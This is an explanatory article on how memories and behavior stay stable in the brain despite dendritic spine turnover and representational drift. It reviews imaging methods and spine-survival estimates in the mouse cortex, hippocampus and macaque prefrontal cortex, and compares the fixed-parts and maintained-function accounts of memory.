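# Stable behavior despite synaptic turnover and representational drift in the brain

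## Synapses, neural codes and the puzzle of stable behavior

Synaptic turnover and representational drift are changes in the brains of adult animals that occur even while behavior stays the same. Synaptic turnover is the loss and replacement of connections between neurons. Representational drift is a gradual change in which neurons become active when an animal visits a given place, smells a given odor or makes a given movement. Researchers observed both once they could track the same connections and cells in a living animal for weeks. These changes are puzzling because memories are usually thought to be stored in the connections between neurons, yet a memory can last much longer than many of those connections.

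### Neurons, synapses and spines

A neuron receives signals mainly on branching extensions called dendrites, and sends signals along a single fiber, called the axon, as brief electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another neuron. When a spike arrives, the axon releases a chemical that binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and makes current flow in it. At an excitatory synapse, where the chemical is usually glutamate, the current brings the receiving neuron closer to firing a spike. Inhibitory synapses have the opposite effect. The strength of a synapse is the size of the response it produces in the receiving neuron, which depends on how readily the axon releases its chemical, how many receptors there are and how much current each one passes.

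Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, small protrusions from the dendrite with a rounded head on a thin neck. Researchers can see spines in a living brain with a light microscope, so they count spines as a proxy for synapses. The proxy is good for excitatory synapses. *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* cites a complete reconstruction of 144 spines from mouse cortex, of which only 3.6% lacked a synapse. Spine counts miss most inhibitory synapses, which lie elsewhere on the neuron.

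Spine size is a measure of synaptic strength because a larger head holds a larger postsynaptic density, the patch of membrane and protein where receptors cluster. In *Geometry and the Organizational Principle of Spine Synapses along a Dendrite*, head volume and the area of that patch correlated at 0.80 to 0.89 in the hippocampus, cortex and striatum, but only at 0.42 in the cerebellum. The same researchers released glutamate onto single spines and recorded larger currents at the cell body when the head was larger. According to *Structural synaptic plasticity across sleep and wake*, heads also grow after long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening that experimenters can induce with intense stimulation, and shrink when they reverse it. In the adult hippocampus, potentiation tends to enlarge existing spines rather than add new ones, so counting spines misses part of the change.

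In living animals, the relation between spine size and synaptic strength looks weaker. Rais and Wiegert (2026), in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, activated input neurons with light in awake mice and measured the calcium response of individual spines. Response and spine volume correlated at 0.27, so volume accounted for about 7% of the variation. The correlation may be low partly because the calcium signal measures strength only indirectly. But plasticity can also alter the relation between a spine's size and its postsynaptic density, according to *Neuronal plasticity affects correlation between the size of dendritic spine*. Spine size is therefore more reliable evidence of the average strength of many synapses than of the strength of any one synapse.

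### Neural codes

A neural code, or representation, is the pattern of activity across a group of neurons that goes with a stimulus, place, action or value. A neuron's tuning describes what it responds to and how strongly, such as which odors make it fire. The word "representation" can suggest more than recordings establish. Rule, O'Leary and Harvey (2019), in *Causes and consequences of representational drift*, use it for any activity that correlates with the stimuli, actions and cognitive variables of a task. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022), in *Representational drift*, warn that some brain areas may hold no map of the outside world. For example, an animal that has learned to turn right at a signal needs activity that leads to a right turn, but that activity need not depict the signal.

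Researchers find out what information a code carries by fitting a decoder, a statistical rule that infers from the recorded activity where the animal was or what it smelled. A successful decoder shows that the information is present, but whether the brain uses it depends on the readout, the way downstream neurons turn the population's activity into their own signals.

### Following the same spines and cells for weeks

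Researchers track spines mainly with two-photon microscopy. They make a few neurons produce a fluorescent protein, fit a glass window over the brain, and scan the tissue with an infrared laser that excites fluorescence only near its focal point. Days later they find the same stretch of dendrite and mark each spine as kept, lost or new. The main source of error is blur, especially in the hippocampus, where spines stand close together. *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* reports that a sharper, super-resolution technique found twice the spine density that ordinary two-photon imaging had shown. Observers miss the loss of a spine that had merged with its neighbor in the image, and they record a false gain when a slight tilt of the tissue makes two merged spines appear separate. Many hippocampal studies also anesthetized the animals at each session, and Rais and Wiegert note that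 repeated anesthesia affects spine stability.

Calcium imaging records activity using an indicator protein that brightens as calcium enters a firing neuron. A microscope can follow hundreds of cells at once this way, though too slowly to time individual spikes. The main risk is in matching cells between sessions, which researchers do by position and shape. They can mistake two cells for one, or one cell for two, and *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* estimates the rate of each mistake separately. Both can make a stable code look unstable. If two cells are mistaken for one, its tuning seems to change, and if one cell is mistaken for two, one neuron seems to fall silent just as another becomes active. Sheintuch, Rubin and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking the Same Neurons across Multiple Days in Ca2+ Imaging Data*, introduced a method that calculates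 the probability that two images show the same cell, and estimated its error rates at under 5%. Even with correct matching, a cell that has slipped out of focus looks inactive. *Simultaneous two-color imaging with a dual-channel miniscope in freely behaving mice* guarded against this with a second, red label whose brightness does not depend on activity.

Chronic electrodes, thin probes that stay in the brain for weeks or months, record spikes directly with millisecond timing and can reach deep regions. Researchers recognize a neuron chiefly by its spike waveform. The brain moves relative to the probe, which distorts the waveform, and over time some neurons leave the probe's range and others enter it. In *Density-based longitudinal neuron tracking in high-density electrophysiological recordings*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified 533 neurons over 18 sessions in one rat's motor cortex,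 but only 56 of them appeared in every session. Identification is less certain with older arrays, because their contacts are so far apart that a neuron normally appears on only one. In *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties*, Lu, Stealey and colleagues (2026) used such arrays in monkeys and set their matching threshold to accept 5% of pairs that they knew to be different neurons.

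Electrode studies can also overestimate stability. If researchers match neurons partly by what they respond to, as several earlier methods did, a neuron whose responses have changed no longer counts as the same neuron and drops out of the data. Huang and colleagues leave response properties out of their final matching step for this reason.

Even when researchers track neurons perfectly, a change in behavior can look like drift. A mouse may hold its head differently in week three than in week one, and a neuron that follows head position will then seem to have changed its response to the task. Driscoll and colleagues consider this hard to rule out completely, though they cite work in which drift persisted after researchers had modeled many behavioral variables. They think tissue damage is a less likely explanation, because electrodes and imaging should injure the brain at different rates but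 show similar rates of drift.

### Five cells on three days

Suppose a mouse runs down the same corridor every day for a drop of water, and researchers record five of its neurons each time it passes one spot. The table gives invented average firing rates, in spikes per second.

| Cell | Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 8 |
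| E | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The firing rates behind each average vary from trial to trial. On day 1, cell A might fire at 8 spikes per second on one run and 12 on the next. This noise does not build up over time, so if it were the only source of variation, the averages on day 21 would match those on day 1, given enough runs.

The five rates grow less similar to those of day 1 over time, with a correlation of 0.66 on day 11 and −0.12 on day 21. This is representational drift, a gradual, accumulating change in a neural code while the task, the stimulus and the measured behavior stay the same. Learning also changes neural codes, but according to *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, learning-induced changes are structured and affect behavior directly, whereas drift looks mostly unstructured. Whether a change counts as drift therefore depends on how well the behavior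 has been measured, and specialists disagree about how to apply the term. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* describes a meeting at which roughly 100 neuroscientists voted on claims about drift and reached little consensus.

Remapping is an abrupt change in the neural code when an animal's surroundings change. If the researchers move the mouse from the corridor to a round box, a different set of cells may start firing immediately, perhaps only C and E. The original pattern returns when they put the mouse back in the corridor.

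Spine turnover and changes in synaptic strength occur at the inputs to these cells. Suppose a stretch of cell D's dendrite carries ten spines on day 1. By day 21, two of them have disappeared and two new ones have formed, which is spine turnover. There are still ten spines, but the survival fraction, the share of the original spines still present, is 0.8. One of the eight survivors has also doubled its head volume, which suggests a stronger synapse but is not turnover. Either change might explain why cell D has started to fire at this spot, as might a change in how easily the cell fires in response to the same input. Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025), in *Statistical learning and representational drift*, count such changes in excitability among the possible causes of drift but consider altered synaptic input a key factor.

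### The puzzle

According to the synaptic account of memory, an experience makes certain neurons fire together, which strengthens the synapses between them. Later, part of the original activity is enough to revive the rest. A memory's engram is the set of cells and connections that the experience changed and whose reactivation brings the memory back. In *Do Synapses Really Store Memories?*, Neuroskeptic (2016) describes the synaptic account as the answer most neuroscientists would give, but reports that the researcher Patrick Trettenbrein disagrees.

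Mongillo, Rumpel and Loewenstein (2017) point out in *Intrinsic volatility of synaptic connections* that if a pattern of connections stores a memory, the stability of the memory depends on the stability of the connections. Yet connections change even when the animal is learning nothing, and some of this change does not require neural activity. Eppler and colleagues attribute the activity-independent change to random molecular events, such as the movement of receptors and the replacement of proteins, and cite a proposal that these random changes are at least comparable in size to those that learning produces.

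If synaptic strengths store memories and dispositions, and those strengths change without any learning, why does behavior stay the same? Suppose that in the example, a downstream neuron adds up the five rates and triggers licking whenever the total exceeds 20. The total is 24 on all three days, so the mouse always licks. But B and C could just as easily have faded while D and E stayed silent. The total on day 21 would then have been 11, and the mouse would have stopped licking.

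These dispositions include skills, habits and learned value, which is the degree to which an animal has learned to treat a stimulus or outcome as good or bad. For example, a tone has negative learned value for a mouse that freezes on hearing it because shocks used to follow. A person's values are broader, though they may rest partly on learned value. Someone who values honesty can give reasons for it, apply it to new situations and revise it after reflection. Experiments that measure freezing, approach or avoidance do not test those abilities.

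### Fixed parts or maintained function

On the fixed-parts view, certain unchanging components store a lasting disposition, so changes elsewhere do not affect it. In the table, the obvious candidate is cell A. The components might be cells, spines or the strengths of certain synapses, but their molecules are not fixed, since synaptic proteins also turn over. Driscoll and colleagues note that a subset of cortical spines appears stable over extended periods, and *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* cites recordings in which some neurons kept their tuning for days while others shifted. If the view is right, these stable components should carry the disposition, and some of the components that learning altered should last as long as the memory. A decoder that uses only the stable cells should keep working for weeks without refitting,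 and destroying those cells should do far more harm than destroying an equal number of changeable ones. Blocking further plasticity should leave an established memory intact.

On the maintained-function view, a disposition lasts because processes in the brain preserve an input-output relation while the components change. Redundancy is part of the explanation. *Stability through plasticity* (Natrajan and Fitzgerald, 2025) models drift as random movement within the solution manifold, the many settings of synaptic weights that yield the same behavior. At the level of activity, the null space of a readout consists of the directions in which a population can change without altering that readout. Shifting spikes from cell B to cell D while the total stays constant is one such change. Rule and colleagues argue that redundancy is not enough and that the brain must keep correcting changes before they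 accumulate and disrupt the output. Rewards, rehearsal or error signals between brain regions could drive the correction. Eppler and colleagues propose that it comes from continual learning of the regularities in the environment, which preserves the similarities between activity patterns while the patterns themselves change. If the maintained-function view is right, no particular spine or cell has to last as long as the memory. A decoder fitted on day 1 may fail by day 21 while a newly fitted one performs as well as the first did originally, and blocking the corrective process should make behavior deteriorate even without damage to the original engram. A mixture is also possible, since Natrajan and Fitzgerald's model can include a stable group of neurons while the rest drift.

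## Cortical spines that last for most of a mouse's life

The fixed-parts view requires components that last as long as the memories they store. Some of the best evidence for such components comes from *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, in which Yang, Pan and Gan (2009) tracked spines in the mouse cortex during learning and for up to 18.5 months of adult life. They imaged layer 5 pyramidal neurons, excitatory cells whose bodies lie deep in the cortex but whose longest dendrites branch just under its surface, where a microscope can image them. They concluded that learning adds a few permanent spines to a much larger set that formed early in life, most of which last until death.

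### Spines that form during learning

Mice learned to run on a rotarod, a turning rod that sped up from 0 to 100 revolutions per minute over three minutes. They had 20 trials a day, and their score was the average speed they reached before falling. Over two days of training, they formed extra spines in the forelimb area of the motor cortex, equal to about 5–7% of all spines there. Mice that ran at a constant slow speed formed no extra spines, so exercise alone does not explain the increase. Trained mice also formed no extra spines in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. After the first two days, more of the same training no longer raised spine formation, but making the mice run backwards did.

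Sensory experience had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues moved other mice into cages hung with strings of beads, which the animals had to push through to reach food and water. Spine formation in the barrel cortex rose by about 5% within two days, but not in mice with trimmed whiskers.

More than 75% of the new spines were gone two weeks later, though more survived in mice that kept training. Across mice, running speed on day 7, the measure of skill, correlated at 0.93 with the share of spines that had formed in the first two days and were still present on day 7. It did not correlate with the total number of new spines accumulated by then (−0.13). But speed also correlated at 0.94 with the share of older spines that the mouse had lost over the week, so these correlations cannot establish whether the added spines, the lost spines or some third change produced the skill.

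*Rapid formation and selective stabilization of synapses for enduring motor memories* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2009) reported similar changes in mice that learned to reach with a forelimb. According to *Spatiotemporal dynamics of dendritic spines in the living brain* (Chen, Lu and Zuo, 2014), a review from the same laboratory, spines began to form as soon as training started, and increased elimination then returned spine density to its original level. In the reaching experiment, the number of spines gained early did correlate with performance. Chen, Lu and Zuo reconcile the two results by linking early spine growth to acquiring a skill and the survival of new spines to retaining it.

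*Remodelling of corticostriatal axonal boutons during motor learning* (2025) found selective survival on the axon's side of the synapse too. It tracked boutons, the swellings where an axon releases transmitter, on axons that run from the motor cortex to the striatum. New boutons were more likely to persist in trained mice than in untrained mice, which lost most of theirs.

Learning can remove spines as well as add them. In the frontal association cortex, mice lose spines when they learn that a tone predicts a shock, and they grow new ones close to the lost ones when the tone later comes without shocks. In *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the activity and survival of spines there over several days. Their statistical model indicates that activity during fear learning protected a spine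 from elimination and made its neighbors more likely to disappear. They inferred this from observed activity because they had no way to keep chosen spines from disappearing.

### From 18.5 months of imaging to a lifetime

Yang and colleagues had very little direct evidence that new spines last long. In the motor cortex, 2 of 42 spines that formed during two days of training were still there at least three months later. In the barrel cortex, 2 of 50 new spines lasted at least five months. With counts this small, the true share of new spines that last this long could be from about 0.5% to 15%.

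They therefore estimated long-term survival indirectly, from the number of new spines that build up between two imaging sessions. If spines form at a constant rate *f*, and a share *S(u)* of them survives to age *u*, the new spines present after an interval *t* amount to

N(t) = f ∫₀ᵗ S(u) du.

If every new spine vanished within days, this total would soon level off. If some last for years, it keeps rising. The measured curve fitted a survival function made of three exponential terms, each describing a group of spines with its own average lifetime:

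- about 1.5 days, for most new spines
- about 1–2 months, for a small fraction
- about 73–80 months, for roughly 0.8% of the spines that form each day.

Some of the four long-lasting spines that Yang and colleagues saw may have belonged to the group that lasts a month or two, since a few spines in that group would still be present after three to five months. From the fit, they estimated that the spines added by two days of new experience and still present at the end of life make up about 0.04% of all spines, or about two million spines in the mouse cortex.

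Spines that already existed in adulthood lasted much better. Of those present at four months of age, 86% remained five months later in standard cages and 83% in enriched ones. Yang and colleagues estimated from survival over 5 to 18.5 months that about 90% of adult spines have an average lifetime of 90 months in standard cages and 71 months in enriched ones.

The average spine lifetime of 90 months expresses a rate of loss. Nobody has seen a mouse spine live that long, since the researchers assume that a mouse lives for 36 months. If each spine's risk of disappearing stays constant, the share that survives for a time *t* is exp(−t/τ), where τ is the average lifetime. If τ is 90 months, about 1.1% of the remaining spines disappear each month, and exp(−36/90) ≈ 0.67 of the original spines last for 36 months. If τ is 71 months, the share is 0.60.

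For spines present at one month of age, the calculation must also allow for the heavy pruning of adolescence. In standard cages, 78% of these spines remained at two months. If 90% of the survivors then belong to the long-lived group, the share still present at 36 months is

0.78 × 0.90 × exp(−34/90) ≈ 0.48.

This matches the published estimate of 48%. For enriched cages, the same calculation with the rounded figures gives 41%, but the published estimate is 37%.

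Longer recordings support the fit for much of the mouse's life. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* (Runge, Cardoso and de Chevigny, 2020) lists earlier measurements by Zuo's team in which 74% of adult spines lasted 18 months and 60% of the spines present at one month of age lasted 22 months. The formula gives 74% and 56%. The claim that spines last for life is still an extrapolation that assumes the risk of loss does not rise in old age.

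The method may also count some replacement spines as survivors. Yang and colleagues imaged most of the 57 mice in the long-term analysis only twice, because repeatedly thinning the skull is difficult. They treated a spine as the same one if it lay within 0.7 micrometers of its expected position, so a spine that disappeared and regrew at the same spot between sessions would look like a single stable spine. Recordings from monkeys, described below, suggest that this does happen, but how often it happens in mice over many months is unclear.

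As a further check, Yang and colleagues estimated the average lifetime of spines from how slowly their total number falls with age. Assuming that spines form at a constant rate, they obtained 70–125 months for dendrites deeper in the cortex. But the total could also fall slowly if spines were short-lived and their rate of formation dropped gradually over the years. The researchers had measured a fairly constant rate of formation only on dendrites near the surface.

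### A skill that outlasted 30% of the spines

If long-lived spines store a skill, the skill should survive the gradual loss of a minority of them. Yang and colleagues trained one-month-old mice on the rotarod for a week and tested them again at four months, when about 30% of the spines present at the start had disappeared. The trained mice still ran better than mice new to the task. Two more days of the same training did not significantly increase spine formation, but running backwards did.

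The result fits the fixed-parts view, since most of the original spines were still present and the old task did not seem to require new ones. But it does not show that the surviving spines held the skill. The 30% loss is an average across the imaged dendrites, and the spines that mattered for running could have been lost at a higher or lower rate. A circuit that kept repairing its output could also lose 30% of its spines and keep the skill.

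### Why two early studies disagreed

In 2002, the first two groups to track cortical spines in adult mice for weeks reached very different estimates of how stable the spines were. In *Long-term in vivo imaging of experience-dependent synaptic plasticity in adult cortex*, Trachtenberg, Chen and colleagues (2002) imaged layer 5 neurons in the barrel cortex of mice aged 6–10 weeks. About 20% of spines disappeared from one day to the next, and new ones replaced them. About 60% lasted at least eight days. When the researchers checked 157 of these longer-lasting spines in three mice about three weeks later, 132 (84%) were still there. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.84 gives the study's estimate that about half of all spines last a month.

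Grutzendler's team, whose work Runge and colleagues review, imaged the visual cortex of four-month-old mice and found that 96% of spines lasted a month. Trachtenberg and colleagues found faster turnover. They estimated that even their stable spines lasted about 120 days on average, and at that rate only about 0.01% would last 36 months. But they acknowledged that longer imaging might reveal a group of permanent spines.

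Trachtenberg and colleagues had replaced a piece of skull with glass, which gives a clear view for repeated imaging. Grutzendler's team, like Yang and colleagues later, ground the bone down to a layer about 20 micrometers thick and imaged through it. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2007), in *Choice of cranial window type for in vivo imaging*, tried both methods on the barrel cortex of the same kind of mouse. Under the glass window, but not under thinned bone, spine turnover was high for the first month after surgery, and glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, became strongly activated, which is a sign of injury or inflammation.

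This is the strongest evidence on the dispute, because the researchers changed the window but kept the cortical area and type of neuron the same. The work was done in Gan's laboratory, which was part of the original disagreement. Trachtenberg and colleagues had also looked for damage and found little. Neurons under the glass had normal electrical activity, spine density stayed the same over time, and electron microscopy showed no spread of glial cells. But Trachtenberg's group began daily imaging only 7–10 days after surgery, well within the month in which Xu and colleagues saw increased turnover.

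Spines also become more stable with age, so the skull is only part of the explanation. Runge and colleagues cite work by Holtmaat's team, who used glass windows for both age groups and found that the share of spines lasting at least eight days rose from 54% in mice aged 5–11 weeks to 73% at six to seven months. Majewska's team imaged mice aged 6–9 weeks through thinned bone and found that 78–89% of spines lasted three weeks, depending on the cortical area. Grutzendler's team saw a higher share last in older mice.

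Spine stability also varies with cell type, and all these studies looked at layer 5 neurons. In another study that Runge and colleagues list, layer 5 neurons in the motor cortex of one-month-old mice lost about 9% of their spines in four days, while neurons in layers 2 and 3 lost about 18%. Even within layer 5, spines on different dendrites may depend on different conditions. In *Myelin Maintenance and Addition Regulate Synaptic Plasticity in the Adult Mouse Cortex* (2026), researchers stopped the brains of adult mice from adding cells that make myelin, the insulation around axons. Two months later, layer 5 neurons in the motor cortex still had an unusually high share of thin, short-lived spines, mainly on their deeper dendrites. The figure of 90% long-lived spines is therefore best supported for the surface dendrites of layer 5 neurons.

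### Spines in monkeys

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex*, extended the evidence to primates. They imaged layer 5 neurons in four macaques aged 3 to 17 years, starting 60 days after fitting the glass window. Across the four animals, 85% of spines were still present after two weeks. About 33% of new spines disappeared within a week, compared with 6% of old ones. These losses among new spines leveled off after three to four weeks, so the survivors seemed to have joined the stable population. In the 13-year-old monkey, 87% of pre-existing spines lasted four months.

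Four months is too short a part of a macaque's life to show how many spines last for years. If the remaining spines kept disappearing at the same rate, about 1.5% would be left after ten years, but a majority could still be there if most of the losses came from a minority of short-lived spines.

The evidence that spines can return to the same spot also comes from the monkeys. When Chen and colleagues imaged two of them in sessions four hours apart, about 1% of spines disappeared and about 1% formed between sessions. A week contains 42 four-hour intervals, yet weekly imaging showed only about 6% of spines lost. The researchers infer that some spines came and went repeatedly at the same sites. Over six sessions, about 10% of sites changed twice, roughly double the share expected by chance.

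| Study | Window | Cortex and age | Interval | Spines still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trachtenberg and colleagues | Glass | Mouse barrel, 6–10 weeks | About 30 days | About 50% |
| Holtmaat's team | Glass | Mouse somatosensory, 6–7 months | 8 days | 73% |
| Majewska's team | Thinned bone | Three mouse sensory areas, 6–9 weeks | 3 weeks | 78–89% |
| Grutzendler's team | Thinned bone | Mouse visual, 4 months | 30 days | 96% |
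| Yang and colleagues | Thinned bone | Mouse barrel, 4 months | 5 months | 83–86% |
| Chen and colleagues | Glass | Macaque prefrontal, 3–17 years | 14 days | 85% |

### Shrinking the spines that learning enlarged

Imaging can show that spines outlast a period of learning, but not that the memory depends on them. Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues (2015) tested whether it does in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*. They modified Rac1, a protein that controls the internal filaments that give a spine its shape, so that light would switch it on, and made it gather only in spines that had recently grown stronger. Shining light on the cortex then selectively shrank those spines.

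After rotarod training, the protein labeled about 100 spines in each of 10–20% of neurons, according to UNC School of Medicine's *Erasing memories of mice with a beam of light*. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that light disrupted the skill when the researchers applied it immediately or one day after training, but not two days after. The researchers' explanation is that by then the label marked spines that had grown spontaneously rather than through learning.

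The damage was specific to the task. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* reports that the mice could still perform a different task they had learned earlier. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* describes related experiments in which mice trained on the rotarod and then on a balance beam. More than half of the spines that beam training strengthened had not been strengthened by rotarod training. When mice repeated the same task, training strengthened the same group of spines again.

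This experiment is much better evidence than a correlation would be that a new skill depends on the spines that learning strengthened. Basu and Lamprecht (2018), in *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines*, conclude from it that a memory lasts only if those spines keep their shape. The experiment does not establish this, because the light reached the spines within a day of training. The maintained-function view also predicts that suddenly shrinking many of the synapses in current use will damage a skill. The two views differ over what would happen if the same spines were shrunk months later. This should disrupt the skill if those spines still hold it, but the mouse should run almost as well as before if other spines have gradually taken over their role. The two-day result cannot decide between these possibilities because, by the researchers' own account, the light was no longer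 acting on the spines that learning had strengthened.

### Persistent spines that change size

A spine can stay in place for months while its size, and probably the strength of its synapse, changes. Loewenstein, Kuras and Rumpel (2011) measured substantial changes in spine size over days to months, and larger spines changed by larger amounts. Measurement error alone does not explain the changes. *In Vivo Volume Dynamics of Dendritic Spines in the Neocortex* found fluctuations within an hour in the visual cortex of living mice, but none in preserved tissue imaged two days apart.

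The fluctuations don't depend on learning either. *Intrinsic Spine Dynamics Are Critical for Recurrent Network Learning* summarizes measurements from slices of hippocampus in which spines kept changing size after drugs had blocked neural activity and the usual mechanisms of plasticity. The typical change in volume over one day was about 0.2*v* + 0.01 cubic micrometers, where *v* is the spine's volume. Large spines therefore change more in absolute terms but somewhat less in proportion. A spine of 0.1 cubic micrometers would typically grow or shrink by about 0.03 in a day (30%), and a spine of 0.5 by about 0.11 (22%).

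How well a strong synapse could hold a memory depends partly on how the changes scale with size. If they are proportional to size, strong synapses lose their relative strength as quickly as weak ones. *Two-factor synaptic consolidation reconciles robustness with pruning and homeostatic scaling* (2025) models synaptic strength as the product of two components and predicts that random changes grow only with the square root of strength. A synapse four times as strong would then fluctuate twice as much in absolute terms, but half as much relative to its strength.

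Given these fluctuations, the imaging supports the fixed-parts view of the cortex only for which neurons are connected, not for the exact strengths of their connections. A memory could survive the fluctuations if it depended mainly on whether a connection exists, or on the average strength of many connections. If it depended on the exact strength of each connection, something would have to keep correcting those strengths.

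Some processes compensate for lost spines. *Direct evidence for dendritic spine compensation and regeneration in Alzheimer's disease models* (2025) describes how researchers used light to destroy spines in the cortex of living mice. On dendrites that lost more than 10% of their spines, the surviving spines grew larger within a day, and more new spines than usual had formed a week later. This could restore the total input to the dendrite, but a new spine restores the original connection only if it meets an axon from the same neuron that the lost spine did. Trachtenberg and colleagues saw two cases in which that may have happened. In each, two different spines from one dendrite appeared to touch the same swelling on an axon at different times.

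Maintenance also goes on inside the long-lived spines. Basu and Lamprecht point out that most of the proteins involved last only hours or days, and even the more stable filaments in a spine turn over within minutes. They propose that small, spontaneous releases of glutamate keep the filaments in a steady state and mark the spine to receive new protein.

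## Hippocampal spines and memory after half the synapses are lost

The hippocampus fits the fixed-parts view less well than the cortex does. Mice need it to remember places and events for at least the first few weeks after learning, but its spines seem to come and go much faster than cortical ones. Most of the evidence comes from CA1, a hippocampal area that receives much of its excitatory input from a neighboring area, CA3. A CA3 neuron usually makes only one synapse with each CA1 neuron it connects to, so the loss of a single spine can disconnect the pair.

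### A mean lifetime of about ten days

In *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015) imaged CA1 through a thin lens lowered into a glass tube above the hippocampus. They imaged the same dendrites in four mice every three days for three weeks and made 4,903 observations of spines. The number of spines per micrometer stayed constant, as did the share that appeared or vanished between sessions.

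The researchers saw 46% of the spines in every session, and the survival fraction leveled off at about 73%. In the cortex, a plateau like this is evidence of permanent spines. But neighboring spines in CA1 often merge in the image, which can make them look more stable than they are. When the researchers imaged tissue slices with both their own microscope and STED, a super-resolution technique, 23% of the objects that had looked like single spines were two spines, and 6% were three.

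Merging hides the loss of either spine in a pair. If each has an independent 26% chance of disappearing within three days, both will disappear only about 7% of the time. A new spine can also grow too close to the site of a lost one to be distinguished from it. Attardo and colleagues estimated a true density of 2.6 spines per micrometer, and their microscope could not resolve spines less than 0.61 micrometers apart. A stretch of that length would hold 1.6 spines on average. If spines were scattered randomly along a line, only about 20% of such stretches would be empty, so an observer would find a spine at most of the old sites even after all the original spines had gone. This calculation exaggerates the problem because real spines point in different directions, but it shows how a plateau can appear without any permanent spines.

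To correct for the blur, the researchers simulated dendrites with known turnover, made blurred images of them and scored those images by eye. This confirmed that they could predict how a given turnover rate would look through their microscope. They then searched for the combination of spine density, share of permanent spines and average lifetime of impermanent spines that best matched the real data. The best match had no permanent spines and an average lifetime of about 10 days.

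At a constant risk of loss, about 50% of spines would then survive for a week, 25% for two weeks and 5% for 30 days. Attardo and colleagues estimate an average lifetime of one to two weeks, which puts survival at 30 days between about 1% and 12%. Models with some permanent spines fitted less well but still reasonably, so a small permanent group remains possible. The correction did not create the difference from the cortex, because when the researchers applied the same method to published cortical data, about 60% of spines were still stable over very long periods.

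Attardo and colleagues suggest that spine lifetimes match how long the hippocampus holds a new memory, which in mice seems to be only three to four weeks. If so, the fixed-parts view could still be right, because the spines would only need to last as long as the hippocampus holds the memory. But the match is only approximate. With an average lifetime of 10 days, half of the spines present during learning would disappear in the first week, while the memory still depended on the hippocampus. Either the memory can tolerate that loss, or it depends on spines that last longer than average, or something compensates for the loss.

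A drug experiment suggests that CA1 spines depend on continuing activity of NMDA receptors, which help to trigger long-term potentiation. When researchers blocked these receptors, spines temporarily disappeared about twice as fast as new ones formed, and spine density fell by 12%. In the cortex, by contrast, blocking the same receptors makes spines more stable.

### Why the estimates disagree

Gu's team (2014) replaced the cortex above the hippocampus with a glass window and found that only a small fraction of CA1 spines appeared or disappeared between sessions. Both they and Attardo and colleagues saw only about one spine per micrometer of dendrite, less than half the density that electron microscopy shows. Nearby spines merged in both sets of images, which probably made them look too stable. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to correct the raw counts.

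In *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* (2018), Pfeiffer, Poll and colleagues reduced the need for correction by using super-resolution imaging in living mice. They followed 14 dendrites in three anesthetized mice and found that 78% of spines were still present after two days and 61% after four. With ordinary two-photon imaging, the four-day figure was 75%. If every spine has the same constant risk of disappearing, the average lifetime is −4/ln(0.608) ≈ 8 days based on the super-resolution images and about 14 days based on the ordinary ones. Blur alone could therefore make spines seem to last almost twice as long as they do.

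Eight days is within Attardo and colleagues' range, but four days of imaging is too short to rule out permanent spines. If 40% of spines were permanent and the rest lasted 3.8 days on average, 75% of spines would survive after two days and 61% after four, which also fits Pfeiffer and colleagues' measurements.

CA1 spines do not all run the same risk of being lost. Pfeiffer and colleagues found that about half of the longer-lasting spines had the large, mushroom-shaped heads typical of strong synapses, compared with 7% of the shorter-lived ones. Klimmt, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses*, tracked more than 3,400 CA1 spines for 13 days. Over a 12-day period, spines present at the start survived 2.7 days longer on average than newly formed ones, and large spines outlasted small ones by about 0.7 days. The figure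 of 5% survival at 30 days may therefore be too low, since it comes from a model in which every spine runs the same risk. But Klimmt and colleagues used ordinary two-photon imaging, in which two spines can blur together and look like one large, durable spine, and this may account for some of the effect of size.

### Changeable spines on a stable dendrite

Rais and Wiegert's recordings of calcium responses in awake mice also show how steadily individual synapses work. The researchers followed 17 dendrites in five mice, in sessions every four days over 16 days, and used light to activate CA3 neurons on the opposite side of the brain.

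Of 929 spines, 175 responded in at least one session. About 82% of those 175 responded in only one session, and about 1% in four. Yet the number of responding spines on a dendrite stayed much the same, as did the dendrite's average response. Rais and Wiegert conclude that a dendrite receives stable input even though its individual synapses fluctuate.

Some of the fluctuation may come from imperfect detection. These synapses often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives, so a weak but lasting connection could exceed the response threshold in one session but not the next. The total could also stay stable without any process regulating it. The researchers tracked about 55 spines per dendrite, and when many spines vary independently, their sum varies proportionally much less than each spine does.

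The larger limitation is that the light activated CA3 neurons on one side of the brain all together, so the experiment showed only that the response to their combined input stayed stable. A dendrite could keep that response while replacing synapses from some CA3 neurons with synapses from others. If remembering a place depends on which CA3 neurons drive a CA1 cell, keeping the total input constant would not be enough to preserve the memory. Supporting the maintained-function view requires evidence that the response to particular patterns of input stays the same.

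Responsive spines were larger and more persistent than unresponsive ones, and they tended to be closer together. Rais and Wiegert expected this spacing because a CA3 axon often makes its few synapses on a CA1 neuron near each other.

### Two days of artificial hibernation

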